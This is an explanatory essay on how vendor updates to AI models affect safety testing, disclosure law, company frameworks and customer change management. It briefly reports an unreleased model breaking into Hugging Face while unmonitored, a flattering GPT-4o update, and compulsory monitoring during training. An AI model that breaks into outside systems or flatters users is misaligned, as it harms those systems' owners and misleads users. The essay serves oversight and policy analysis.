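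Grading errors further increase the number of prompts needed. If the grading program marks 1 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, false positives outnumber true positives, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 prompts per version even if the program catches every harmful answer. People could check the flagged answers by hand, but few customers could afford to do this after every update.

### When an old result is still good evidence

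Vendors can fairly reply that most changes are small and that an old result is still good evidence about a slightly different system. They can add that many updates make a system safer. OpenAI reported that its 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. After the update, someone relying on test results from August would have thought the model worse than it was.

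This reply works best for properties that depend on most of a model's training and have a wide margin. If a model failed at every stage of a task, a new system prompt or slightly lower numerical precision is unlikely to make it succeed. Command of a language, general knowledge and average scores on large benchmarks also usually survive small updates. Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability tends to stay valid longer than evidence that it lacks one, because the ability probably remains in the weights even if the vendor adds a filter, whereas more computation or a new tool may enable a model to do something it couldn't do when tested.

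The reply is much weaker for tone, refusals and anything else that a prompt or filter can change overnight. One prompt revision made Grok talk about "white genocide". The reply is also weak for abilities close to a threshold, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show, and for rare failures that the original test was too small to measure.

As with compressed models, a stable average can hide important changes. Between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, the overall HealthBench score fell only from 55.4 to 54.1 per cent. But the newer model did 10.1 points worse at asking for relevant details before referring a user to a doctor, and 4.4 points better at asking for important information that was missing. A clinic that uses the model to decide who needs an appointment would care more about the 10.1-point drop than the overall score.

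Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the rate of harmful answers by a tenth, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). A vendor that compares each version only with the one before could approve all ten because no single increase looks alarming. The vendor would notice the increase if it also compared each new version with a fixed older one.

### What changing versions do to research

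Scientists who study commercial models have trouble repeating each other's work. Suppose one team publishes a finding about how GPT-4o answers questions on vaccines, and a year later another team gets a different result. The first team may have made a mistake, the model may have changed, or the difference may be chance. Abraham and Bucknall note that setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed reduces variation within one snapshot but does not guarantee that the same snapshot will be available later. Once a vendor retires the snapshot, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

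Scores published in different system cards are also hard to combine. When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it tests the latest versions of the older models. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI warned that results for models such as o3 might therefore differ slightly from those it had published earlier. Using the latest versions makes the comparison within one card fairer, but a researcher who graphs progress across several cards may be mixing versions of the same model.

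Chance alone can produce differences that look like progress. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on a programming test differed by up to 6 points. They calculate that researchers would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time with 45 tasks, and that with 445 tasks they would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five.

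Researchers can record the exact model identifier, the dates, the settings and the version of the harness, and keep the raw answers. They can also repeat some runs unchanged to see how much the results vary. If they are studying language models in general, they can use an open model and save a copy of its weights. But a team that wants to know how ChatGPT advises teenagers has to study ChatGPT, and its results will describe ChatGPT as it was during the weeks of testing. If the team can pay for repeated tests, it may learn more from a small test every month than from one large test. Chauvin and colleagues mention one such project, DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost five dollars a day.

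## When a change is large enough to require new testing or disclosure

A vendor can't repeat every safety test after every edit. Suppose a full evaluation takes ten working days and the vendor changes its chatbot twice a week. It will make about four more changes while it tests the first. The vendor has to decide which changes are large enough to test again. Laws and company policies mostly set that threshold with words such as "substantial", "significant" and "material", which a vendor in a hurry can interpret loosely enough to avoid retesting.

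A retest can take weeks of expert work, while an entry in a public log takes a few minutes, so it makes sense for many more changes to require disclosure than retesting. Few existing rules distinguish between the two.

### Three European thresholds

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment is the check a provider carries out before selling the system. A substantial modification is a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, another company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

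This definition covers the whole system, so a new prompt or tool can meet it, just as new weights can. But the provider can exempt many later changes by describing them in the first assessment.

A different threshold applies to companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields says that if the company can't find out or estimate the original model's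 compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

If a vendor trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A medical software company that uses 10²² operations to fine-tune the model on discharge letters is below that threshold by a factor of 2,000. The European Commission intends this result. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and that even then their obligations are limited.

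A company can usually measure or estimate compute, and a high compute threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The cheap techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute would, and a new system prompt uses no training compute.

The one-third compute threshold also doesn't apply to the original vendor. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any further development of a model by its original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle, "never a new model". The provider's existing duties under the Act continue, but the threshold doesn't help a customer whose vendor has retrained a model and kept its name. Abraham and Bucknall describe the threshold as guidance on Article 25, but that article concerns high-risk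 systems, so it is clearer to keep the two thresholds separate.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering the vendor's own updates. Developers of the most powerful models can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and it requires them to keep a report on each model's risks up to date. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI will update such a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

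These examples include changes outside the weights, which is an advantage over a compute threshold. But the duty applies only when OpenAI already has grounds for concern. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests "from time to time", possibly when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't promise to run them for every update.

### California and New York

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review, its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. Since January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has required a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an older one.

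The section contains no measure of "substantially modified". Each large developer sets its own threshold in a published safety framework, which must describe how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The developer must also comply with its framework and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. If a company promised a new report after every 5-point rise on a certain test, a regulator could hold it to that. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports for substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a criterion for deciding which models those are.

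OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that California requires, but it doesn't contain the phrase "substantially modified". The nearest equivalents are the triggers for updating EU reports, which OpenAI applies to models subject to the EU Act, and the occasional lighter tests. OpenAI may intend these to cover California too, but a reader can't tell from them whether a particular update would need a new report there.

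Even a published report can omit the change that users care about. Its basic contents are the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The list does not include a comparison with the previous version's behaviour, so a developer could release a model that flatters users much more than the last one and publish a complete report without mentioning flattery.

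New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These duties don't depend on how much a model has changed, so they would not require a vendor to report new weights, a new prompt, a new tool, a higher effort setting or a default-on feature unless a critical incident followed.

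### What AI companies promise to retest

Companies' own safety frameworks can also go further than the law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and to any updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability for which OpenAI has not already assessed safeguards. Examples include a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding "significant new features", if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

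The framework also covers smaller updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This trigger is hard to apply because OpenAI has to run some kind of test to discover an increase it didn't expect, and the framework doesn't specify one. A footnote adds that OpenAI's distilled, fine-tuned or quantised versions of a model that was below the "High" danger level will ordinarily need no further safety measures. This exemption is sensible for quantised copies, which seldom gain abilities, but less so for fine-tuned ones.

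Precautions can fail when they depend on what a developer expects a model to do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to the chief scientist's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning for all models at or above a certain level of capability, which requires about 20 per cent more computation. Staff still have to judge which models reach that level, but they no longer have to predict which of those models will cause trouble.

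The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 fell far below this threshold. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September it was still using the old thresholds in *Path to Astra*, where it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework for this. These plans could tighten control over training, but they don't settle how large a change to a released product must be before OpenAI retests it.

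In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic uses a phrase much like California's, saying developers should update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was more precise. Anthropic would comprehensively assess a model if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. It counted a model as notably more capable if either its results on automated tests matched a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that includes better training methods as well as more computation) or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

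Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, similarly called for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both revised their policies since then, so these figures are examples of how to set a threshold, not current commitments. Under either rule, new weights would have counted towards the next evaluation. Anthropic's rule could also have covered a new tool or a higher effort setting, since these are other ways to get better performance from a model. A new system prompt or a default-on feature would not normally have triggered an evaluation under either rule.

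### Five changes compared

The table applies the main rules to five kinds of change. "Possible" means that the answer depends on the effect of the change.

| Rule | New weights | New system prompt | New tool | Higher effort setting | Default-on feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Possible, if unplanned | Possible, if unplanned | Possible, if unplanned | Possible, if unplanned | Possible, especially if it adds a purpose |
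| EU one-third compute rule | Only after very heavy retraining by another company | No | No | No | No |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | If capabilities change materially | Unlikely | If risk rises materially | If risk rises materially | If risk rises materially |
| California's SB 53 | If substantial by the developer's criterion | Unlikely | Depends on the criterion | Depends on the criterion | Unlikely |
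| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | New frontier models, and updates with unexpected gains | Unlikely | If it is a significant new feature | Usually covered by earlier tests | If it is a significant new feature |

A higher effort setting is the easiest of the five to test in advance. OpenAI's framework calls for testing dangerous capabilities at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If a model can't carry out an attack under those conditions, raising the default from medium to high should make little difference. OpenAI still treats these results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

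A lower effort setting would probably trigger none of the rules except, perhaps, the one for high-risk systems. The other rules are meant to identify models that have become more dangerous, not worse at their work. Claude Code users who got less thorough answers in March 2026 would not have been entitled to a retest. The May 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt would probably not have required one either, although it changed the chatbot's behaviour more visibly than most retraining does.

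Default-on features raise another problem because they may change only the number of people exposed. Suppose a writing assistant gives dangerous advice once in a million uses. If it is off by default and used a million times a day, it will give such advice about once a day. If the vendor switches it on for everyone and use rises to 100 million times a day, that becomes about 100 times a day. A capability test would give the same result before and after the change. The Code, as OpenAI describes it, refers to a model's "use", which could cover this, but only if somebody counts a larger audience as a material increase in risk.

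### Five updates of two points

Any threshold also needs a baseline version to compare against. Suppose a vendor fully retests a model only if its score on a hacking test rises by more than 5 percentage points, then releases five updates that each raise the score by 2 points. If each update is compared with the one before it, none triggers a full retest, but if each is compared with the last fully tested version, the third update does.

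| Update | Total rise | Rise since previous version | Rise since last version tested in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6, so the vendor retests |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

If the vendor compares each version with the one before, it will never retest, even though the score has risen by 10 points. If it compares each version with the last one it tested in full, it will retest at the third update. The second method also removes an incentive to split updates. Under the first, a vendor could avoid a retest by dividing a 6-point improvement into three releases.

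The second method is also statistically better. If a model answers about 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a 2-point rise is hard to distinguish from chance, while a 6-point rise is fairly clear. A vendor whose model had really improved by 6 points would still measure a rise of 5 or less more than a quarter of the time. If the danger begins at 5 points, it would therefore be safer to retest at a measured rise of 3 or 4.

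After each retest, the next version is compared with a higher score. This is acceptable if the vendor checks each time whether the new version is safe enough. If it checks only whether the new version is close to the last approved one, the score can keep rising indefinitely through a series of approved steps. The vendor therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a score above which it won't release the model without stronger safeguards.

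The five changes may also come from different teams. One might retrain the model, another add a tool, and a third give it a longer memory. If the vendor counts only changes to the weights, it will record a 2-point rise when the system people use has risen by 10 points. The vendor has to test the whole served system to get the total right.

Regular reviews can help where test scores are too noisy or incomplete. Anthropic's old six-month rule guaranteed that small improvements would eventually lead to a full assessment, even if no test showed a large jump. OpenAI similarly decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models under the Code. It considers how capabilities have changed since the last update rather than the last release, which is the right comparison for small steps.

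But OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The first exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date. However, customers often keep using an older model for months after its successor appears. During that time, the older model may no longer count among the "most capable" and could drop out of the six-monthly check.

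### Three triggers with separate duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. One, the capability trigger, applies if a change moves benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The vendor must then evaluate the model again in full under Article 55 of the EU Act, which covers models with systemic risk, and may also have to reconsider the system's status under Article 25.

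A drift trigger applies if the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount while its name stays the same. A vendor could measure this by converting each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and comparing the results from before and after the shift. It could also count how often the model still follows a required format, which matters to deployers whose programs read the answers. The vendor only has to update its documentation, which is a lighter duty than for a capability trigger.

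A component trigger applies when the vendor changes part of the system around the model. Abraham and Bucknall list system prompts, classifiers, document retrieval components, routing policies, tool access, compute limits and tokenizers. The vendor must log each such change publicly within a fixed period, whatever its effect.

The component trigger is the most useful of the three because it requires no judgement about whether a change is material. It would have required Anthropic to log the lower effort setting for Claude Code in March 2026 and the word limit it added to the prompt in April. A user who noticed curt answers in mid-April could then have looked up what changed that week. xAI would have had to log the edit to Grok's prompt, although an employee who bypasses a company's review process may also leave the change out of the log.

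The list doesn't include model weights. A vendor would have to log an extra comma in a system prompt, but could replace the model without notice if the new one stayed below the capability and drift thresholds. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o might have stayed below them if the prompts used to measure drift had not invited flattery. Adding weights to the list would fix this with little extra work, since a vendor knows when it has replaced a model. The list also omits features turned on by default, unless turning them on changes a prompt or a tool.

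The proposal could also miss a large change made in small steps. Abraham and Bucknall define the capability trigger by the shift that "a change" produces, so five changes of 2 points each could add up to 10 points without triggering a 5-point threshold. Measuring from the last version the vendor evaluated in full would avoid this. Abraham and Bucknall also leave open which behaviours should count and where to set the drift thresholds, and regulators would have to decide both before the system could work.

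### Gaming, cost and unread notices

Vendors could game the capability and drift triggers by training a model to do well on the chosen prompts while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall call this a Goodhart effect, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. This can happen even if a vendor doesn't intend to cheat, because if engineers know that a set of 1,000 prompts determines whether they face weeks of retesting, they will naturally fix problems on those prompts first.

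The researchers suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they accept that neither will end the problem. New prompts make scores harder to compare. If a model scores 70 per cent on last year's prompts and 76 per cent on this year's, the new prompts may just be easier. To check, the evaluator has to run the old version of the model on the new prompts, so the vendor must keep that version available. The vendor can also read any secret prompt that reaches its computers, so outsiders would need to keep a large supply and use each one only a few times.

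A component log is harder to game by training because it records edits rather than scores. A vendor could still hide an important edit among trivial ones or describe it as "configuration improvements". Each entry should therefore include at least the component, the date, the affected products and the changes the vendor expects for users. Checking that a log is complete would require access to the vendor's internal records, which the public doesn't have.

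The proposal's burden on a vendor depends on which duty applies. A retest that can detect a small rise in rare failures may need about 7,800 prompts per version. A five-person firm that adjusts its prompt ten times a week would have to grade 78,000 answers a week to test every edit that thoroughly. It could not do this and would probably stop making improvements. But the full evaluation under Article 55 would fall on developers of models with systemic risk, who have more resources for it. Logging takes much less work, because software teams usually keep a record of every edit already and can publish parts of it automatically.

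Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to object to the compliance costs, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Some of this resistance is reasonable. If a regulator punishes late log entries severely, a vendor may hesitate to fix a dangerous filter over a weekend. The reporting period should let vendors fix urgent problems first and explain them afterwards. The rules could also let vendors withhold details that would help an attacker. California similarly lets developers redact their published documents for security if they describe and justify the redactions.

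However, a company's size is an imperfect guide to risk. A small company that gives a hospital's chatbot access to prescription records may create more danger than a large one that adjusts the tone of a film guide. Small firms could be exempt from full evaluations but still have to log changes to tools and prompts in sensitive uses. The proposal is meant mainly for models that vendors run on their own computers. If a firm downloads an open model and modifies it, the original developer can't log the change and may not know about it.

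The most serious practical objection is that nobody would read the notices. A vendor that changes five components a day would publish 1,825 entries a year, and a deployer that uses four such vendors would receive 7,300. Ferrario and Hatherley's warning that unimportant information can overwhelm users applies fully here. A vendor could even benefit, since it could truthfully say that it had disclosed a harmful change even if nobody had read the notice.

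This is a strong objection to sending every entry to every customer, but a weaker one to keeping the log. A deployer whose contract summaries suddenly got worse on a Tuesday could search the log for changes made that day without reading the rest. With a machine-readable log, which only two of the nine vendors in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer, her software could pick out changes to the components she uses. Vendors could then reserve emails and on-screen notices for changes that set off a capability or drift trigger, or that send data to a new company.

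A log contains only the changes that a vendor knows it has made. In August 2025 Anthropic could have recorded the routine adjustment to how it distributed requests among its servers, but it could not have recorded that this would make its routing fault much worse. Finding such faults requires continuous tests like those Anthropic introduced afterwards, even in weeks when the log contains no changes.

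## How organisations can manage changes made by vendors

A customer who learns of a change from a log still has to decide how to respond. Most large organisations have a procedure, called change management, for changes to their own software. For example, a housing association might use a program to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. An employee who wants to alter how the program sorts them submits a proposal explaining what would change and why. A colleague reviews how the change would affect people such as the plumbers who receive the urgent jobs. Staff test the new version on a separate copy of the program, and a manager or committee approves it. Staff then release it in stages, perhaps to one district first, and keep the old version so that they can roll back (return to it) if something goes wrong.

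This procedure works only if the association controls the change. If a vendor replaces the language model that the program relies on, no employee files a request, so the procedure never starts. A reviewer who does hear of the change can't judge its impact from a notice that mentions only "improvements". The association may have no separate copy to test, so the first requests the new model sorts may be real ones. The vendor may treat silence as approval, as Microsoft did in its July 2026 notice about OpenAI's models. It also stages the release to suit itself, so two clerks in the same office may have different versions on the same day. Only the vendor has the old version, so the association can't restore it without the vendor's help.

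### What the remedies cost

Pinning gives the customer a lot of control for little effort, but only until the vendor retires the snapshot. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a recent example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` would retire on 30 November, which left them 61 days to move. OpenAI had also scheduled the shutdown of its Evals dashboard and API, which developers use to test models, for 30 November. A team that depended on both had to rebuild its tests just when it needed them to choose a new model. Pinning also means that a customer who skips four releases gets all their changes at once, which makes it harder to work out which release caused a problem.

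Advance notice helps only if it gives the customer enough time to complete its own procedure. If the housing association's committee meets every 30 days, a 15-day notice that arrives on a random day has an even chance of expiring before the next meeting. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, proposed a longer period in draft contract terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026). Contractors would have had to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a company that supplied the AI. But a long notice period delays improvements for every customer, including those who would have accepted them at once. It also discourages late corrections if each one restarts the notice period.

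During parallel running, the vendor keeps both the old and new versions available. The customer sends the same requests to each but acts only on the old model's answers. Suppose the association receives 6,000 repair requests a month and pays two cents to sort each one. A month of parallel running adds $120 to its bill. If the two versions disagree on 4 per cent of requests, staff have to examine 240 disagreements, which takes 12 hours at three minutes each. Staff time is therefore likely to cost more than the second model. The vendor also has to keep enough hardware running for both versions, which can be expensive for a large model.

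An organisation can use these remedies only for AI it knows it has, so it needs an inventory of the AI inside the software it buys. For each product, the inventory should record at least the AI functions, whose model they use, whether they are switched on, which contract covers them and which employee is responsible. Zava also recommends listing each model's retirement date. Vendors can supply some of this information, and GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used.

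The inventory goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. When Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, it replaced the old switch for Anthropic's models with a new one and moved their use from Anthropic's commercial terms to its own. European customers who had opted in under the old arrangement had to opt in again. An inventory that recorded only "Claude: on" would have been wrong about the setting and omitted the new contract. A small organisation can't follow every product this closely, and should start with those that handle confidential material or affect decisions about people.

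A right to refuse an update is harder for a vendor to grant. If customers could accept or refuse each of ten independent updates, the vendor might have to maintain 1,024 combinations. More realistically, a vendor could keep the whole previous version available for a fixed time, let customers switch off the new function, or let them leave without a penalty. A rollback can't undo what the new version has already done, such as leaving a tenant without heating for a weekend because it marked her broken boiler as routine. The association therefore also needs staff who can sort requests by hand for a few days and who practise this occasionally.

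### Forty changed answers behind one average

A customer with notice of an update and access to both versions still needs a way to compare them. The usual method is a regression test, which runs a fixed set of requests through the old and new versions to find out what has got worse. Suppose the association tests both versions on 1,000 past repair requests that an experienced employee has marked as urgent or routine. Each version sorts 92 per cent of them correctly, but the new version gets some requests wrong that the old one got right.

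| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 900 | 20 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 20 of the old version's mistakes and makes 20 new ones, so average accuracy is the same, but the outcome has changed for 40 requests.

In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) define a drift statistic that captures this:

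D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here x is a request drawn from those the system receives, and gₜ(x) is the outcome version t of the system produces for it. In their examples, the system might answer, decline to answer, pass the request to a person or authorise an action. In the association's case, the outcome is urgent or routine. The regression set puts the estimate of D at 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. If the 1,000 requests are a random sample of the association's work, the true figure probably lies between about 3 and 5.4 per cent.

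Abbas and colleagues stress that drift is not a fault in itself, since an update may improve outcomes. The statistic identifies the requests that somebody should inspect. If the 20 new mistakes are dripping taps marked as urgent, the association will pay for some unnecessary weekend visits. If three of them are gas leaks marked as routine, it should refuse the new version however many mistakes the update has corrected. D is 4 per cent in both cases, because it counts every change equally. Abbas and colleagues deal with severe harms separately, by setting a maximum probability for each that applies regardless of any savings elsewhere.

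The statistic also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. Suppose the program writes a short note for the plumber as well as sorting the request. If the new version's note no longer mentions that a tenant is deaf and won't hear the doorbell, D doesn't change. The association would have to check the notes separately. It also needs some recent requests alongside the fixed set, because last year's requests may not cover the heat pumps it installed this spring.

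Some of the drift may be due to chance. The association can estimate how much by running the old version twice. If the two runs disagree on 12 requests, chance could account for about 12 of the 40 changes. The association should also keep the original version's answers, because small changes can add up over several updates.

Using the same requests for both versions makes a real decline easier to detect. Suppose the new version corrected 10 mistakes and made 30 new ones, so that accuracy fell from 92 to 90 per cent. If the association had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 requests, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12 per cent of the time. With the same requests, it can examine only the 40 whose results changed. If neither version were better, each change would be equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur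 only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

### Rules in four fields

Few customers can negotiate all these remedies themselves. Regulators and large public buyers have more power, and in four fields they have made quite different choices about who learns of a change and who approves it.

| Field | Who must be told | When | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing | The agency that holds the contract | Within seven days after the contractor identifies a harmful material change | The contractor decides on the change, but the agency can suspend use |
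| US banking | Nobody, under the guidance itself | No fixed time | The bank decides whether to use the model |
| US medical devices | The regulator and the users | The regulator in advance, through a plan, and users through the labelling | The regulator authorises the plan, and the manufacturer approves each change under it |
| Vehicles under UN Regulation 156 | The vehicle's user, and the approval authority if an approved system is affected | The user before the update runs | The approval authority for changes that affect the vehicle's approval, and otherwise the manufacturer |

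Federal agencies have two sets of rules. The first is *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB). Its strictest requirements are about testing. Contracts must let an agency evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every three or six months, and vendors must give it the access and time to do so. An agency that does its own evaluation must use its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. This is difficult with a hosted model because the agency has to send the test questions to the vendor's computers, though it can keep the correct answers to itself.

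OMB is much less strict about changes. It encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release, or that vendors roll back versions that fail. It asks agencies only to "consider, where relevant" requiring notice of new AI features. An agency that tests twice a year and receives no notice could therefore use a worse model for almost six months before finding out.

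GSA's contract clause, in force since 19 October 2026, adds deadlines. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the contractor must report a material change within seven days if the change makes the system's output more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or weakens its safeguards. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. Zava notes that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the report is not advance warning. This starting point also gives an advantage to contractors that never test their updates, because they have nothing to report.

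Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to both versions, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, with the contractor's prompts and filters in place. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor's standard ban on benchmarking should not stop these tests.

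An agency often buys from a contractor that doesn't control the model. If another company retires the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that an earlier GSA draft, from June, assigned separate duties to the model's developer, the company that hosts it, the company that configures it and the company that delivers the finished product. That division matched the ways a system can change, since the developer might retrain the model while the host compresses it. The final clause drops the definitions of these roles and makes the main contractor responsible, which is simpler for the agency but puts the duty on a company that may be the last to learn of a change.

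GSA's final clause covers default-on features better than the earlier rules did. OMB's memo excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, and GSA's June draft had a similar exception. The final version explicitly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. But it is a temporary deviation from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow, and each contracting officer decides whether to add it to existing contracts. Will reports that if an update makes a system worse, the government can suspend its use "at any time". That protects the public, but the agency has no right to get the old model back.

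On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, which includes a section on models that banks buy from vendors. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the principles still apply when a bank can't validate a vendor's model or obtain the information it has asked for. The guidance is addressed to banks and doesn't oblige vendors to tell them anything, so a bank has to secure notice of changes through its contract.

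The guidance also leaves out the models that change most often. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, says in its bulletin (OCC, 2026) that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that buys a statistical model to score loan applications can use the guidance to manage updates, but it has no equivalent for a chatbot that drafts its letters to borrowers. Rapid change is a fair reason to delay detailed rules, but it is also why banks need some rule about updates. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, only when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones.

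The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the FDA set out the details for AI in guidance it finalised in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

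Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 90 per cent of strokes in a separate set of scans. If a version finds only 88 per cent, the company may not release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to be used on children for the first time, it will probably need a new application. The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, but this does not give the hospital the right to refuse an update.

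This approach suits AI well because the regulator reviews the test and the pass mark once, and the manufacturer can then update quickly. The housing association could put a small version in its contract, allowing the vendor to replace the model without asking if the new version sorted at least 92 per cent of the 1,000 requests correctly and marked no gas leak as routine. A vendor with thousands of customers won't run a separate test for each, so the association would have to run it during a period of parallel access. But such a plan catches only the problems its tests cover, and OpenAI could have followed one and still released the flattering GPT-4o.

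UN Regulation 156, which the European Union, Japan and other countries apply, covers software updates to vehicles. A manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a sound process for managing updates, and the authority then issues a certificate that lasts for at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any system that the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval. Before an over-the-air update runs, the manufacturer must tell the vehicle's user what the update is for, any changes to the vehicle's functions and how long it will take. Afterwards, it must tell the user whether the update succeeded. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

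The regulation requires manufacturers to inform users but not to obtain their consent. Its most useful idea for AI is an identification number for the software that matters to each approval, which an inspector can read through the vehicle's diagnostic port. The manufacturer has to change the number when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. This comes closer to a chain of custody than anything the nine AI vendors in Abraham and Bucknall's study offer. But this depends on the software being inside the vehicle. A voice assistant in the dashboard may send questions to a model on a vendor's computers, and the vendor can replace that model without sending the car an update.

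### When waiting does more harm

All these procedures take time, and sometimes the old version is more dangerous than the new one. If attackers have found a way to make a model reveal customers' data, the vendor should repair the system before announcing the change. Each day of notice would give those attackers another day to exploit the flaw, and a detailed announcement would help others find it.

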